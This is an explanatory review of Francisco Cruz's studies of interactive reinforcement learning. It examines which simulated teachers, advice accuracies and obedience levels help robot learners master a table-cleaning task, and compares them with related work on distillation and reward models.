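# Francisco Cruz's study of what makes a good teacher in interactive reinforcement learning

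## The question, the robot task and how advice enters learning

Interactive reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial, error and reward while a teacher, either a person or another program, gives it advice. In *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2018) studied what makes a good teacher by having simulated robots teach one another to clean a table. Their main conclusions were that a teacher with broad experience of the task helped its learners more than one that earned a higher score but knew only one way of doing the job, and that correct advice mattered more than frequent advice.

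The teachers in the study were programs that had already learned the task alone, not humans. The researchers simulated human error by assigning each program a probability of giving wrong advice. Using programs gave them tight control over the advice, but their conclusions concern only programs until someone tests them with people.

The study grew out of Francisco Cruz's doctoral research at the University of Hamburg. *Teaching Robots With Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Cruz, 2017) gives it its own chapter, before the experiments with spoken and gestured advice. The guiding analogy is "parental scaffolding", in which caregivers support an infant through a new task and often help less as the child improves. Robots need help because learning alone takes them a long time. In *Training Agents With Interactive Reinforcement Learning and Contextual Affordances* (Cruz, Magg and colleagues,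 2016), a robot learning an earlier version of the table task alone needed more than 400 attempts to finish it for the first time. At attempt 1,000 it still succeeded only about 35% of the time. Learning this way is slow in a simulator, and a real robot would also break many cups.

### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent (here, the program that controls the robot) is always in some state, a description of its current situation. Each action it takes leads to a new state and a reward, which is a number. Nobody tells the agent which action was right. It has to collect as much reward as possible in the long run by working out a policy, a rule for which action to take in each state. An episode is one attempt at the task from start to end.

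Rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them, so the agent keeps a table of estimates. The entry Q(s, a), or Q-value, is its current estimate of the future reward from taking action a in state s. Cruz and colleagues used an update rule called SARSA, after the five things that go into it (state, action, reward, state, action):

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r′ + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the state the agent was in, a is the action it took, r′ is the reward it then received, s′ is the state it reached, and a′ is the action it will take next. The discount factor γ (gamma) sets the weight given to later rewards. The study used 0.9, so a reward one step further off is worth 90% as much. The term in brackets is the difference between the agent's new estimate of the action's value and its old one. The learning rate α (alpha), 0.3 in the study, sets what fraction of that difference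 the agent adds to the old estimate at each update.

Suppose the robot values a move at 0.50. It makes the move, receives a reward of −0.01, and values its next action at 0.60. The new evidence comes to −0.01 + 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.53, so the estimate rises slightly, to 0.509. If the move instead ruins the task, the reward is −1 and the episode ends, so there is no next action to value. The gap between the new evidence and the estimate is then −1.50, and the estimate falls to 0.05 in a single update.

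An agent that always took the action with the highest Q-value could settle on a mediocre strategy and never find a better one. Cruz and colleagues therefore used ε-greedy action selection with ε (epsilon) set to 0.1, so the agent takes its best-known action 90% of the time and a random one the other 10%. Some random actions are harmless, but others end the attempt, even late in training. The shortest solution to the table task takes 15 actions, and the agent has only about a one in five chance of taking that many without a random pick.

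Each experiment trained 100 agents for 3,000 episodes, and every agent started with random Q-values between 0 and 1.

### The table-cleaning task

The robot stands at a table with a left and a right section. Its hand starts at a third location, called home, where the sponge belongs. A cup stands on one of the sections, chosen at random. The robot has to wipe both sections, which requires moving the cup, and finish with the sponge back home and its hand empty. It works with one hand, so it can't hold the cup and the sponge at the same time, and this accounts for most of the task's length.

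The robot has seven actions: get, drop, go home, go left, go right, clean and abort. Abort sends everything back to the start, with both sections dirty again. The simulator handles reaching and grasping, so the robot learns only the order of the actions. A state consists of what the hand holds, where the hand and cup are, and which sections are clean. That gives 53 states from which the robot can still complete the job.

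The robot can complete the task by two routes. On the shorter one, it wipes the empty section first, then moves the cup onto it and wipes the other section. On the longer one, it moves the cup first, wipes the section where the cup stood, puts the cup back and wipes the remaining section. Cruz and colleagues count 23 states on the short route and 31 on the long one.

The 2016 version of the task had 46 states and a coarser list of actions, but Cruz and colleagues had already worked out the shortest complete sequence for it, and Cruz repeats that sequence in the dissertation for the seven-action version. Say the cup is on the left:

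1. The robot gets the sponge, goes right, cleans, goes home and drops the sponge (five actions).
2. With its hand free, it goes left, gets the cup, goes right and drops the cup on the clean section (four more).
3. It goes home, gets the sponge, goes left, cleans, goes home and drops the sponge (the last six).

Finishing the task earns a reward of 1, and every other step earns −0.01 to discourage detours and loops. A perfect run on the short route takes 15 actions and earns 0.86 in total, while the long route takes at least 20 actions and earns at most 0.81. Discounting widens this small gap, making the short route worth about 0.15 from the first step and the long one about 0.05. Both figures are far below 0.5, the average starting Q-value, so early in the task the Q-values of untried actions are usually too high. A new learner therefore has to try many poor actions before their Q-values fall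 enough for it to stop choosing them.

Some actions lead to a failed state, from which the robot cannot complete the task. Reaching one gives a reward of −1, equal to the penalty for a hundred ordinary steps, and ends the episode. The robot fails if it drops the sponge anywhere but home, drops the cup at home, reaches for a second object with its hand full, or tries to clean the spot where the cup is. When it holds the sponge directly above the cup, three of its seven actions (get, drop and clean) lead immediately to a failed state.

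### How advice enters

A teacher can intervene in this process at two points. In reward shaping, the teacher adds to or changes the reward after the learner has acted. In policy shaping, as Cruz and colleagues use the term, the teacher names the next action before the learner acts. They chose policy shaping with later human teachers in mind, because people reward earlier events and things they expect the robot to do next, as well as its last action.

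Cruz and colleagues describe a teacher with two numbers taken from *Policy Shaping*, a 2013 paper by Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues that introduced a method called Advise. The likelihood L is the probability that the teacher responds at all, and the consistency C is the probability that a response agrees with the best policy. The teacher in *Policy Shaping* was also simulated, but it labelled an action "right" or "wrong" after the learner had performed it, whereas the teacher in Cruz's study supplies the action itself.

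The 2016 algorithm of Cruz and colleagues runs as follows:

1. The learner performs an action and observes the reward and the new state.
2. It picks its next action by the ε-greedy rule.
3. With probability L, the teacher replaces that pick.
4. A teacher that intervenes looks up the new state in its own table of Q-values. With probability C it supplies the action with the highest value there, and otherwise the action with the lowest.
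5. The learner updates the Q-value of the action from step 1, using as a′ whichever action now stands, its own or the teacher's. It then performs a′, and the cycle repeats until the episode ends.

The teacher has no influence on the first action of an episode or on the reward, and the learner does not record who suggested each action. Advice affects learning only through the Q-values, which each advised action changes twice. When the learner carries out the action, the result changes the estimate for that action. Before that, in step 5, the advised action has already changed the estimate for the preceding move, because SARSA's update uses the value of the action the agent will actually take next. In the earlier example, if the next action were worth −0.30 instead of 0.60, the estimate for the preceding move would drop from 0.50 to about 0.27, even though there was nothing wrong with that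 move.

The 2018 study added a third number, learner obedience O, the chance that the learner follows the advice it receives. It was meant to mimic human learners, who do not always do as they are told. At O = 0 the learner ignores its teacher completely, which is the same as the autonomous learning baseline. The learner does not judge the advice, so when O is low it ignores good and bad suggestions in equal proportion.

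At any step after the first, the chance that the learner carries out a wrong instruction is the product of three probabilities, L × O × (1 − C). With the study's base value of L = 0.25, a C of 0.75 and full obedience (O = 1), that chance is one in sixteen. Over the 14 advisable steps of a shortest run, the chance of carrying out at least one wrong instruction is nearly six in ten. Cutting O to 0.25 lowers it to about two in ten, but the learner then also ignores three quarters of the good advice.

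How much damage a wrong instruction does depends on how the program picks it. In 2016, the program picked the teacher's worst action from a list filtered by a neural network. The network had learned to predict the outcome of each action in each state, and it blocked actions that lead to a failed state. The researchers call this filter contextual affordances. Because of it, wrong advice could waste the learner's time but could not end the attempt. The 2018 study dropped the filter, and Cruz and colleagues do not state there how they chose wrong advice.

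The dissertation only partly explains how a teacher errs. Section 3.4, on parent-like advice, lists the kinds of advice (one for each action) and the channels for it (speech, gestures or a direct signal between programs), but does not cover mistakes. In the experiments with the filter, described in section 4.3.2, wrong advice is the action the teacher values lowest. Cruz preferred this to a random action because it kept bad advice distinct from the learner's own exploration. Chapter 5, on the 2018 study, does not repeat this rule.

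Most likely, the rule carried over and the filter did not. If so, wrong advice would very often have led to failure, since the actions a trained teacher values least are the ones that once earned it a reward of −1. Cruz and colleagues report that wrong advice led to failed states in many cases, which fits this reading, although random mistakes would also have caused some failures. A person who makes a mistake will seldom choose the worst available action, so a teacher with a C of 0.75 in this study probably does more harm than a person who is wrong equally often.

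The study's measure C, called "consistency", refers to how correct the advice is, not how steady it is over time, and the algorithm can judge correctness only against the teacher's own table of Q-values. Griffith and colleagues assumed a teacher who knows the right answer but whose message sometimes arrives garbled, whereas a teacher in the table-cleaning study knows only what it learned in its own training. In a state it never visited, its Q-values are still the random numbers it started with, so its "best" action there is arbitrary even at C = 1.

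## Which trained agent teaches best: simulations of specialists and generalists

Cruz and colleagues doubted that the agent with the most reward would make the best teacher, because an agent can earn a lot by mastering one route through a task and ignoring the rest.

### Three agents that learned alone

To get a pool of possible teachers, the researchers trained 100 agents alone on the table-cleaning task. The agents differed mostly in the route they settled on. "Specialist-A" agents took the short route most of the time, "specialist-B" agents mostly took the long one, and "polymaths" used both about equally. The researchers then picked one agent of each type to study.

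| Agent | Total reward | Mean visits per state | Standard deviation of visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist-A | 333.15 | 1,121.21 | 1,570.75 |
| Specialist-B | −535.18 | 1,561.15 | 1,628.70 |
| Polymath | −12.82 | 1,307.51 | 947.96 |

The standard deviation measures how unevenly an agent spread its visits across the task's states. Specialist-A repeatedly visited the states on the short route and never reached some of the others, while the polymath visited every state.

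The rewards cover all 3,000 training episodes, including the early failures, so even specialist-A averaged only 0.11 per attempt, against 0.86 for a perfect run. The rewards also make the polymath look worse at the task than it was. If the mean visits cover all 53 states, specialist-A took about 20 actions per attempt and the polymath about 23. Together with the rewards, these counts imply that specialist-A finished roughly 65% of its attempts, the polymath 61% and specialist-B 54%.

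Cruz and colleagues propose choosing the teacher with the most even experience:

T* = argmin σᵢ, over all agents i in A

Here A is the set of trained agents, σᵢ is the standard deviation of agent i's visits, and T* is the agent with the smallest σᵢ. Among the three agents in the table, T* is the polymath.

Heat maps of the Q-values show that uneven experience leaves gaps in an agent's knowledge. Specialist-A has a block of states in which every action has about the same value, so it has no basis for preferring one action to another. Specialist-B has a similar gap elsewhere. The polymath's values separate good actions from bad ones in both regions.

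### What their learners gained

Specialist-A and the polymath then each taught 100 new learners. Specialist-A's learners collected reward a little faster than agents learning alone, but after about 400 episodes the two groups were at a similar level. The polymath's learners improved faster and reached a higher reward. They also behaved more alike, with the number of visits to a given state varying much less between learners.

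The likely reason is that a learner advised on only a quarter of its steps mostly chooses for itself and soon leaves the teacher's usual route. If it moves the cup before wiping anything, for example, it starts on the long route, where specialist-A may have little or no experience. The action specialist-A rates highest there is often one it has never tried, and it may end the attempt. The polymath has been through those states many times.

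In his dissertation, Cruz describes this as a difference in consistency, with the polymath's learners receiving less incorrect advice. That is an inference from the heat maps and reward curves, since the experiment did not measure how often each teacher was right.

The comparison used only one agent of each type as a teacher. Averaging over 100 learners evens out chance differences between them, but any quirk of the one polymath or the one specialist still affects the result. Cruz and colleagues had 100 trained agents available and could have tested several of each type. They also judged the differences from averaged curves, without a statistical test.

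The study did not use specialist-B as a teacher, which makes it harder to tell why the polymath's learners did better than specialist-A's. The polymath had about 17% more state visits than specialist-A, so its learners may have benefited from the amount of its experience as well as the breadth. Specialist-B had the most visits of all, concentrated on one route. If its learners had also done worse than the polymath's, breadth would be the better explanation.

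### A rule that measures spread

The selection rule is weaker than the finding behind it because it doesn't measure competence. An agent that wandered evenly through the states without learning much could be selected. Suppose another agent never cleaned anything because it failed on the first action of all 3,000 attempts by trying to clean with its hand at home. It would have 3,000 visits to the starting state and none to the other 52, giving a standard deviation of about 410. That is less than half the polymath's, so the rule would rank this agent higher.

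Dividing the standard deviation by the mean number of visits would fix this case, and the polymath would still rank first of the three. But it would not rule out the agent that wanders evenly among states. Cruz and colleagues write that a good trainer "not only collects more rewards" but also has well-distributed experience, but their formula leaves out reward, and their polymath earned 346 less than specialist-A. Their results better fit the looser claim that, among agents that can all do the task, breadth may be worth some loss of reward.

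Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem with language models in *In Good GRACEs*. They trained small models on answers from 15 other models, a method called distillation, and looked for a score that would identify the best teacher in advance. One candidate, G-Vendi, measures only how varied the training signal is. Because random answers are very varied, it ranked the learner itself above all 15 teachers, but a learner trained on its own answers got only 4% of problems right. Their own score, GRACE, combines variety with how well the answers suit the learner. On a set of school maths problems, GRACE's rank correlation with the learner's results was 0.86, compared with 0.44 for G-Vendi.

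### Steady players in Pac-Man

In *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas tested which statistics of a teacher predict its learners' success in the arcade game Pac-Man. Their teachers also told learners which action to take, but only once every four steps and at most 1,000 times in all. Five of the six teachers had different discount factors, from 0.05 to 0.999. The sixth used R-learning, which has no discount factor and works from the average reward per step. After training, each teacher played 500 games alone.

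The best player averaged 3,634 points. The two most helpful teachers averaged 2,608 and 2,493, and 2,493 was the lowest average of the six agents. But these two teachers had the lowest coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of an agent's game scores divided by their mean), at 0.28 each, compared with 0.33 for the best player and at least 0.44 for the rest.

Fachantidis and colleagues measured how much a trained agent's scores vary from game to game, whereas Cruz and colleagues, in the table-cleaning study, measured how unevenly an agent's visits were spread across states during training. An agent that follows one route flawlessly has steady scores and uneven visits, so it would look like a good teacher by the first measure and a bad one by the second.

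A second Pac-Man experiment weakens the case for the coefficient of variation. Fachantidis and colleagues trained 30 teachers with identical settings and let each advise a learner. The learner's score had a correlation of −0.3 with the coefficient and +0.3 with the teacher's average score. Only the first correlation was statistically significant, though the second was close. Since the two correlations are the same size, they give little reason to prefer one statistic to the other, and the positive one suggests that better players were, if anything, better teachers.

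Cruz and his colleagues explain why good players can give bad advice. A Q-value estimates future reward on the assumption that the agent keeps following its own policy. A learner that takes one piece of advice and then returns to its own policy may never collect that reward. Advice that is right for the teacher can therefore be wrong for the learner, even in a state the teacher knows well.

### Practice in the learner's situations

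Recent work on language models comes closer to testing the mechanism in the table-cleaning study. In on-policy distillation, the learner writes its own answer and the teacher evaluates it piece by piece, so the teacher has to work from whatever point the learner has reached. *Meet Students Where They Are* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well teachers do this. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, solved 61% of competition maths problems from scratch, but only 29% when it had to continue from the first half of a learner's attempt. The researchers did not compare this with the teacher continuing its own half-finished answers, so part of the drop may come from the length of the text or the difficulty of what remained.

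They then trained the teacher to finish learners' attempts. Its score on fresh problems fell by 6.6 points, but its learner's average rose from 31.5% to 35.3%. The same amount of extra training on whole problems produced a weaker learner. This supports Cruz and colleagues' explanation but points to a different rule for choosing teachers. A teacher needs practice in the states its learners reach, and practice spread evenly across all states is only a rough substitute.

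A teacher may also have to give up its own best route. In *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024) built a maze with a safe path through lava. The teacher could see the path, but the learner could not tell it from the lava. A teacher trained in the usual way took this shortcut, which its learner could not copy. When the researchers penalised the teacher for acting differently from the learner, it took a longer route that the learner could follow. The method also raised learners' success rates in flying a drone past obstacles and opening a drawer with a robot arm.

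### Whether accuracy is enough

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked a similar question about reward models in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* These programs score a language model's answers as a stand-in for human judgement, and training then pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers. A reward model's accuracy is the share of answer pairs it ranks in the right order, regardless of how far apart the scores are.

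Razin and colleagues define reward variance as the variance of the scores across the answers that the language model is likely to give. If those answers all score nearly the same, training is slow, even when the scores rank them perfectly. They proved that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum time.

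In one experiment, researchers compressed the scores of a perfectly accurate reward model without changing their order. A language model with 2.8 billion parameters improved more slowly under it than under less accurate reward models, which ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of its answers correctly. Across the reward models tested, the variance of a model's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the true improvement after one pass through the training data. An average of variance and accuracy had a higher correlation, 0.94.

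A reward model's accuracy matters, but it is not enough. With an inaccurate reward model, longer training can raise the scores while the answers get worse. The best reward model also differed between language models, so no single ranking of teachers holds for every learner. The argument about variance does not apply directly to the table-cleaning robot, because its teacher passes on only the top-ranked action and not the gap between that action and the next best.

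### Whether stronger models teach better

Panigrahi and colleagues compared 15 teachers and found a correlation of only 0.11 between a teacher's own score and its learner's. The learner taught by the strongest teacher, a LLaMA model with 70 billion parameters, scored 7.7 points below the best learner.

Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, had more control over the teachers because they trained all 24 themselves, varying the model size and the amount of training text. Stronger teachers generally helped their 1.7-billion-parameter learner more, up to a point. Among the teachers trained on the most text, one the same size as the learner improved the learner's results on standard tests by 4.3%, while one nearly five times larger improved them by 2.8%. The weakest teachers made the learner worse.

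Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, found a sharper reversal, in which the strongest of four teachers was the least effective. Its learner stayed near 2% on a hard maths competition, and its signal tended to favour the learner's wrong answers over its right ones. The best teacher was the second strongest, however, so the result gives no reason to look for weak teachers. The stage of training can matter too. *Ministral 3* (2026), by the developers of the models of that name, reports that a stronger teacher did not produce a stronger learner in the initial training on large amounts of text, but that later training continued to benefit from one.

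## How often, how correct and how closely followed: simulations of imperfect advice

When Cruz and colleagues compared teachers, they fixed the amount of advice at a quarter of the learner's steps. They then varied the probability of feedback (L) and its consistency (C), setting each to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and learner obedience (O), which they set to the same four values and to 0. For each combination, they plotted the average reward over the first 500 episodes.

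### Correct advice and frequent advice

The correctness of the advice (C) mattered most. With C at 0.75 and the frequency of advice (L) at 0.25, learners did not earn noticeably more than agents learning alone. With C at 1, they earned much more, even if they followed only a quarter of the advice. Raising L made little difference by comparison. At C = 1, reward passed 0.5 however often the teacher gave advice, and at C = 0.75, more advice slightly lowered it.

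Results differed so much between C values of 0.75 and 1 that Cruz and colleagues ran a finer test, with L at 0.25 and C at 0.8, 0.85, 0.9 and 0.95. The learners behaved much like autonomous ones when C was 0.8, and much like learners with a perfect, fully obeyed teacher when it was 0.95.

Simple arithmetic explains much of this steepness. A shortest run has 14 steps at which advice can be given, and at each one the chance of following a wrong instruction is L × O × (1 − C). The percentages below are calculated from this formula with L at 0.25. Cruz and colleagues do not give them.

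| C | Shortest runs with at least one wrong instruction followed, O = 1 | The same, O = 0.25 | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 60% | 20% | No clear gain over learning alone |
| 0.80 | 51% | 16% | Similar to learning alone |
| 0.85 | 41% | 12% | In between |
| 0.90 | 30% | 8% | In between |
| 0.95 | 16% | 4% | Similar to perfect advice |
| 1.00 | 0% | 0% | Much better than learning alone |

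A teacher who is right three times out of four will make a mistake in most attempts at a task this long. Over the shortest possible run, a learner that always obeys this teacher follows about 2.6 correct instructions and 0.9 wrong ones, and gains almost nothing. A learner that obeys a perfect teacher a quarter of the time follows only 0.9 correct instructions per run but gains a lot. In this task, one wrong instruction seems to cancel out the benefit of two or three correct ones.

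Learners that followed only a quarter of the advice did much better than fully obedient ones when C was low, but worse when C was high. Cruz and colleagues conclude that disobedience is an effective way to suppress bad advice, but it also suppresses good advice because the learner ignores advice at random. L and O therefore affect the learner only through their product, so a learner that obeys half the advice it hears is in the same position as an obedient learner whose teacher speaks half as often. Low obedience helps under a poor teacher only as much as hearing from that teacher less often would.

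The program most likely chose wrong advice by picking the action the teacher valued lowest, but one reported result fits badly with this explanation. With L and O both at 1 and C at 0.75, a learner would follow at least one wrong instruction in 98% of shortest runs. If every wrong instruction had ended the attempt, reward would have dropped almost to −1, but Cruz and colleagues describe only a slight decrease. Either they were describing the general trend rather than the most obedient learners, or many of the wrong instructions did not end the attempt.

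### Advice to a learner that already knows the task

The teacher's instruction replaces whatever action the learner was about to take, including a random exploratory one. This matters late in training, because a learner that had fully learned the short route would still pick a random action on 10% of its steps. At every step of that route, exactly one of the seven actions ends the attempt immediately, so random picks would make about 19% of its attempts fail. A perfect teacher who gave advice at every opportunity would cut that to about 1% without teaching the learner anything.

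Cruz and colleagues measured reward while the teacher was still advising, so some of the late gain from perfect advice may come from fewer slips rather than better learning. Testing the learners afterwards, with the teacher silent and exploration switched off, would have separated the two effects.

The same reasoning shows why a fairly good teacher can become a burden as the learner improves. On the short route, a trained learner's own pick ends the attempt one time in 70. If wrong instructions are always fatal, following the teacher is safer only when C is above 98.6%. If a wrong instruction is a random choice among the other six actions, the threshold is still 91%. A beginner with random Q-values makes a fatal pick about one time in seven, so even a teacher whose every mistake is fatal is safer to follow once C passes 86%.

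### When mistakes cannot end the attempt

In the 2016 experiments by Cruz and colleagues, the contextual-affordances filter blocked fatal actions. Learners with the filter but no teacher finished every attempt. They needed about 100 actions at first and fewer than 20 within 100 episodes.

The researchers set L to 0.5 and varied C from 0.1 to 0.9. Advice that was right only half the time still reduced the number of actions early in training. Less accurate advice slowed learning, although the robot still learned the task eventually. Even a C of 0.8 had brought no clear benefit on the unfiltered task. The two versions of the task also differed in their states and in L, but the most obvious reason that less accurate advice helped here is that mistakes had less serious consequences.

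However, advised learners ended up with a lower final reward than unadvised learners with the same filter at every C tested, including 0.9. Once the robot knew the task, a teacher who was wrong on one instruction in ten mostly caused it to take unnecessary steps.

The level of accuracy at which advice starts to help therefore depends on how much harm a mistake does, how long the task is, how much the learner already knows, and how the experimenter makes the teacher err. *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning* (2025), a study of learners that choose among several teachers, also uses the teacher's lowest-valued action as wrong advice, explicitly to make every error harmful.

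### Counting votes instead of obeying

A learner can also treat advice as evidence and wait for more of it. In the Advise method of Griffith and colleagues, the learner keeps a running count of the teacher's "right" and "wrong" labels for each action in each state. If Δ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is a good one is

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

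With C = 0.75, a lead of one vote gives 75% confidence, a lead of two gives 90%, and a lead of three gives 27/28, or about 96%. Only the lead counts, so three votes to none gives the same confidence as thirteen to ten. With C = 0.55, reaching 96% takes a lead of 16 votes, and with C = 0.5 no number of votes is enough.

The learner then multiplies the probabilities from the teacher's labels by those from its own experience and uses the result to choose an action. Early on, its own estimates are vague, so the teacher's labels mostly determine its choices. Later, strong evidence from experience can outweigh a few bad labels.

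Griffith and colleagues tested this on small versions of the arcade games Pac-Man and Frogger. With L at 0.5 and C at 0.8, learners using Advise beat unadvised ones by 13% of the maximum possible reward in Pac-Man and 22% in Frogger. With constant, perfect feedback, the gains were 77% and 45%. The tasks and the kind of advice differ from those in table cleaning, but the results show that advice with a C of 0.8 can still help.

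The formula depends on two assumptions, one of which is that errors are independent. This holds for a program that errs at random, but not for a teacher with a gap in its knowledge. The specialist teacher in the table task would give the same poor advice each time the learner reached a state the teacher didn't know, and counting repeats would make the learner more confident in that advice.

The other assumption is that the learner knows C. When the true value was 0.8 and the learner assumed 0.55, it made so little use of the feedback that it learned about as slowly as an agent with no advice. Assuming 1.0 sped up learning in both games, though Griffith and colleagues warn that overconfidence can lead to a poor policy, especially if feedback is rare. They left estimating C during learning to future work.

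### Obedience that falls with experience

Cruz and colleagues suggested a different remedy in 2018, in which the learner's obedience would start high, fall as it gained experience, and rise again if it entered unfamiliar territory and its reward dropped. They did not test this, but the arithmetic above supports it, since a teacher who is safer than a beginner can still be more dangerous than a trained learner.

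In their 2016 experiments, Cruz and colleagues had already tried a cruder form of fading. They multiplied L by 0.95 after every episode to imitate a teacher who gets tired. The learners did well at first, then needed more actions as advice became less frequent and they began trying poor choices on their own. After about 25 episodes, with L down to 28% of its starting value, they were improving again from their own experience. All the advice was correct (C was 1 throughout), so the experiment could not show the benefit of withdrawing bad advice.

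In later work, the learner remembered advice but relied on it less over time. In *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Bignold, Cruz and colleagues had the learner store each instruction with the state it was in at the time. When the learner returned to that state and the adviser was silent, the learner repeated the stored action with a probability that started at 80% and fell by 5% each episode. The rest of the time, it chose its own action.

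The test task was mountain car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The main simulated adviser gave advice on about 47% of steps and was right 94.87% of the time, rates taken from an earlier trial with people. Without the decay, the learner improved quickly but then got worse, because wrong instructions accumulated in its memory until the car could no longer build enough momentum to climb the hill. With the decay, it learned the task almost immediately.

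Storing advice also saved the adviser work. Learners that discarded advice after one use received an average of 134,590 instructions per experiment, while those that stored it received 255. But when the adviser was right only 47% of the time, learners that stored advice did worse than those that discarded it, because they kept repeating the adviser's mistakes.

The design makes such mistakes hard to correct. The simulated adviser never comments twice on the same state, so no later comment can contradict a wrong one. Storing advice saves effort but removes the repetition that Advise depends on.

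A learner can notice that an adviser's suggestions often turn out badly even if it doesn't know the right action. In the table task, an instruction that immediately ends the attempt is plainly wrong, and a learner that recorded who suggested each action could use these failures to estimate how often its teacher was mistaken. Bignold and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic when they argue that a learner should gradually drop all instructions because it can't identify the wrong ones without already knowing the solution.

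### Advice for similar situations

Exact states rarely recur in tasks with continuous measurements, so a stored instruction is of little use unless it also applies to similar states. One solution is for the adviser to give a rule that covers many states. In *Broad-persistent Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, Cruz, Bignold and colleagues (2022) report that a simulated car learned about as well from 2 rules as from 232 separate instructions. Each rule was to steer away from an obstacle on one side. The rules were helpful but not optimal, because driving fast sometimes means passing close to an obstacle. A mistaken rule also affects every state it covers, so replacing instructions with rules is safest when the adviser is reliable.

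The learner can also do the grouping, as in *A Broad-persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning in Robotic Environments* (Nguyen, Cruz and Dazeley, 2021), where it sorted states into clusters and stored one action for each. The task was to balance a pole on a moving cart. With the 94.87%-accurate adviser, learners that stored advice mastered the task 100 episodes sooner than learners that did not. With the 47%-accurate adviser, neither group mastered it. The whole task had only three clusters, so an instruction that was correct for one state could be wrong for many others in its cluster. The researchers recognised this and let the stored advice fade after a few steps.

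Liang and Cruz (2026), in *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, replaced the clusters with a neural network that compares the last 16 states with earlier situations. The learner retrieves up to five similar memories. In the pole-balancing task, it acts on them only if at least three out of five agree. The learner reused stored advice about 28,000 times, compared with 6,032 times under clustering and 18 times when it needed an exact match. Early learning improved, but in tasks with continuous actions the old advice could hold the learner back later.

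Liang and Cruz also tried an adviser who was right 90% of the time instead of always, and found the method about as sensitive to errors as earlier ones. They point out that it finds relevant advice without checking whether the advice is good. They tested the less accurate adviser only on a simulated four-legged robot, where the method averages the retrieved actions instead of taking a vote, so a wrong instruction has some influence even when the other four are right. The test therefore does not show how well voting would have worked. Voting ought to help, since a majority of five independent instructions, each 90% reliable, is right 99% of the time.

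### Estimating how reliable an adviser is

Several recent methods estimate reliability directly. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes one in which experts say which of two attempts is better. The program uses these comparisons to learn a reward function and, for each expert, a trust weight α. If one attempt earns ΔR more reward than the other, the predicted chance that the expert prefers it is σ(αΔR), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). Trust rises when the expert's choices agree with the learned reward and falls when they don't.

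Suppose the reward is fixed and ΔR is 1. For an expert who is right 75% of the time, the updates balance when σ(α) = 0.75, which gives an α of about 1.1. For an expert who guesses, α is 0. For one who is right only 25% of the time, α is about −1.1, and the program reads that expert's preferences in reverse. The positive value is the natural logarithm of 3, which is also the weight that Griffith and colleagues' formula gives each vote when C is 0.75. The newer method in effect learns the number that Advise needed as an input.

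Reversing the sign of the reward and of every trust weight leaves all the predictions unchanged, so we cannot tell from comparisons alone whether the honest experts are the ones with positive weights. That requires outside information, which a table-cleaning robot has because its task rewards success and penalises failure whatever the teacher says.

*Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025) applies Bayesian inference to advisers who suggest actions. The agent keeps a probability for each possible type of adviser and updates it with new evidence. Suppose an adviser is equally likely to be the type that is right 95% of the time or the type that is right 50% of the time. One wrong suggestion lowers the probability of the better type from 50% to 9%, while one right suggestion raises it only to 66%. The method can also track changes in an adviser's reliability, which a fixed C cannot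 represent.

Their agent can also ask for a suggestion, at a penalty, when it expects the answer to outweigh that penalty. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers some support for asking at the right moment. In a simple game, giving the learner the rule "whenever you are on a ladder, go up" before training made learning much worse. In a block-stacking task, a learner that asked for advice where it was most uncertain consistently earned more than one without advice. Because the tasks differed, the results do not show how much of the benefit came from the timing and how much from better advice.

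## What happens when the advice comes from people: recorded speech and human trials

The advisers described so far were all programs, including those whose accuracy researchers set to match people's. When people give the advice, the learner may mishear an instruction, and the teacher's mistakes may follow a pattern that a fixed error rate leaves out.

### A recorded voice

In his dissertation, Cruz isolated the effect of mishearing. A program with full information about the table-cleaning task chose each instruction and played it as a recording of a human voice. Cruz used a program rather than a person so that he could control how often the learner, a simulated Baxter robot, got advice. The robot had to match what it heard to one of seven actions.

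The recordings covered 33 sentences, with several wordings for the same action, such as "take the sponge" and "lift the sponge". Google's voice search turned each recording into ten possible transcripts. The robot's software compared the sounds in each transcript with those in the 33 sentences and picked the closest match, so it always produced a valid instruction, even when recognition was poor.

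Cruz compared five microphones. At one metre, the error rate ranged from 3.03% of sentences with the best to 30.30% with the worst, which corresponds to one and ten errors in 33 sentences. He then ran the learning experiment 100 times with each of these two microphones, setting the probability of feedback (L) to 0.2 and its consistency (C) to 0.9. A correct instruction therefore reached the learner on 17.45% of steps with the best microphone and 12.55% with the worst (L × C × the share of sentences recognised). Both groups finished the task in fewer actions than robots learning alone, and Cruz found no significant difference between them.

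Wrong advice was rarer and less harmful in the speech experiment than in the 2018 study, so the two results may not conflict. They seem to because only about 70% of the sentences came through the worst microphone correctly, and advice with a C of 0.75 brought no clear gain in the 2018 study.

Wrong advice was rarer than in the 2018 study because a teacher that failed the consistency check now said nothing instead of giving a wrong instruction. The consistency parameter, C, therefore affected only how often the teacher gave advice. All the wrong instructions came from mishearing, which affected about 5.5% of steps with the worst microphone and 0.5% with the best.

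It was less harmful because Cruz brought back the contextual-affordances filter to check the spoken instructions. The printed algorithm checks the learner's own action twice and never checks the spoken instruction, but the robots finished every attempt, which suggests that the program Cruz ran did check it. Some errors would have done no harm, because the robot mistook one wording for another with the same meaning.

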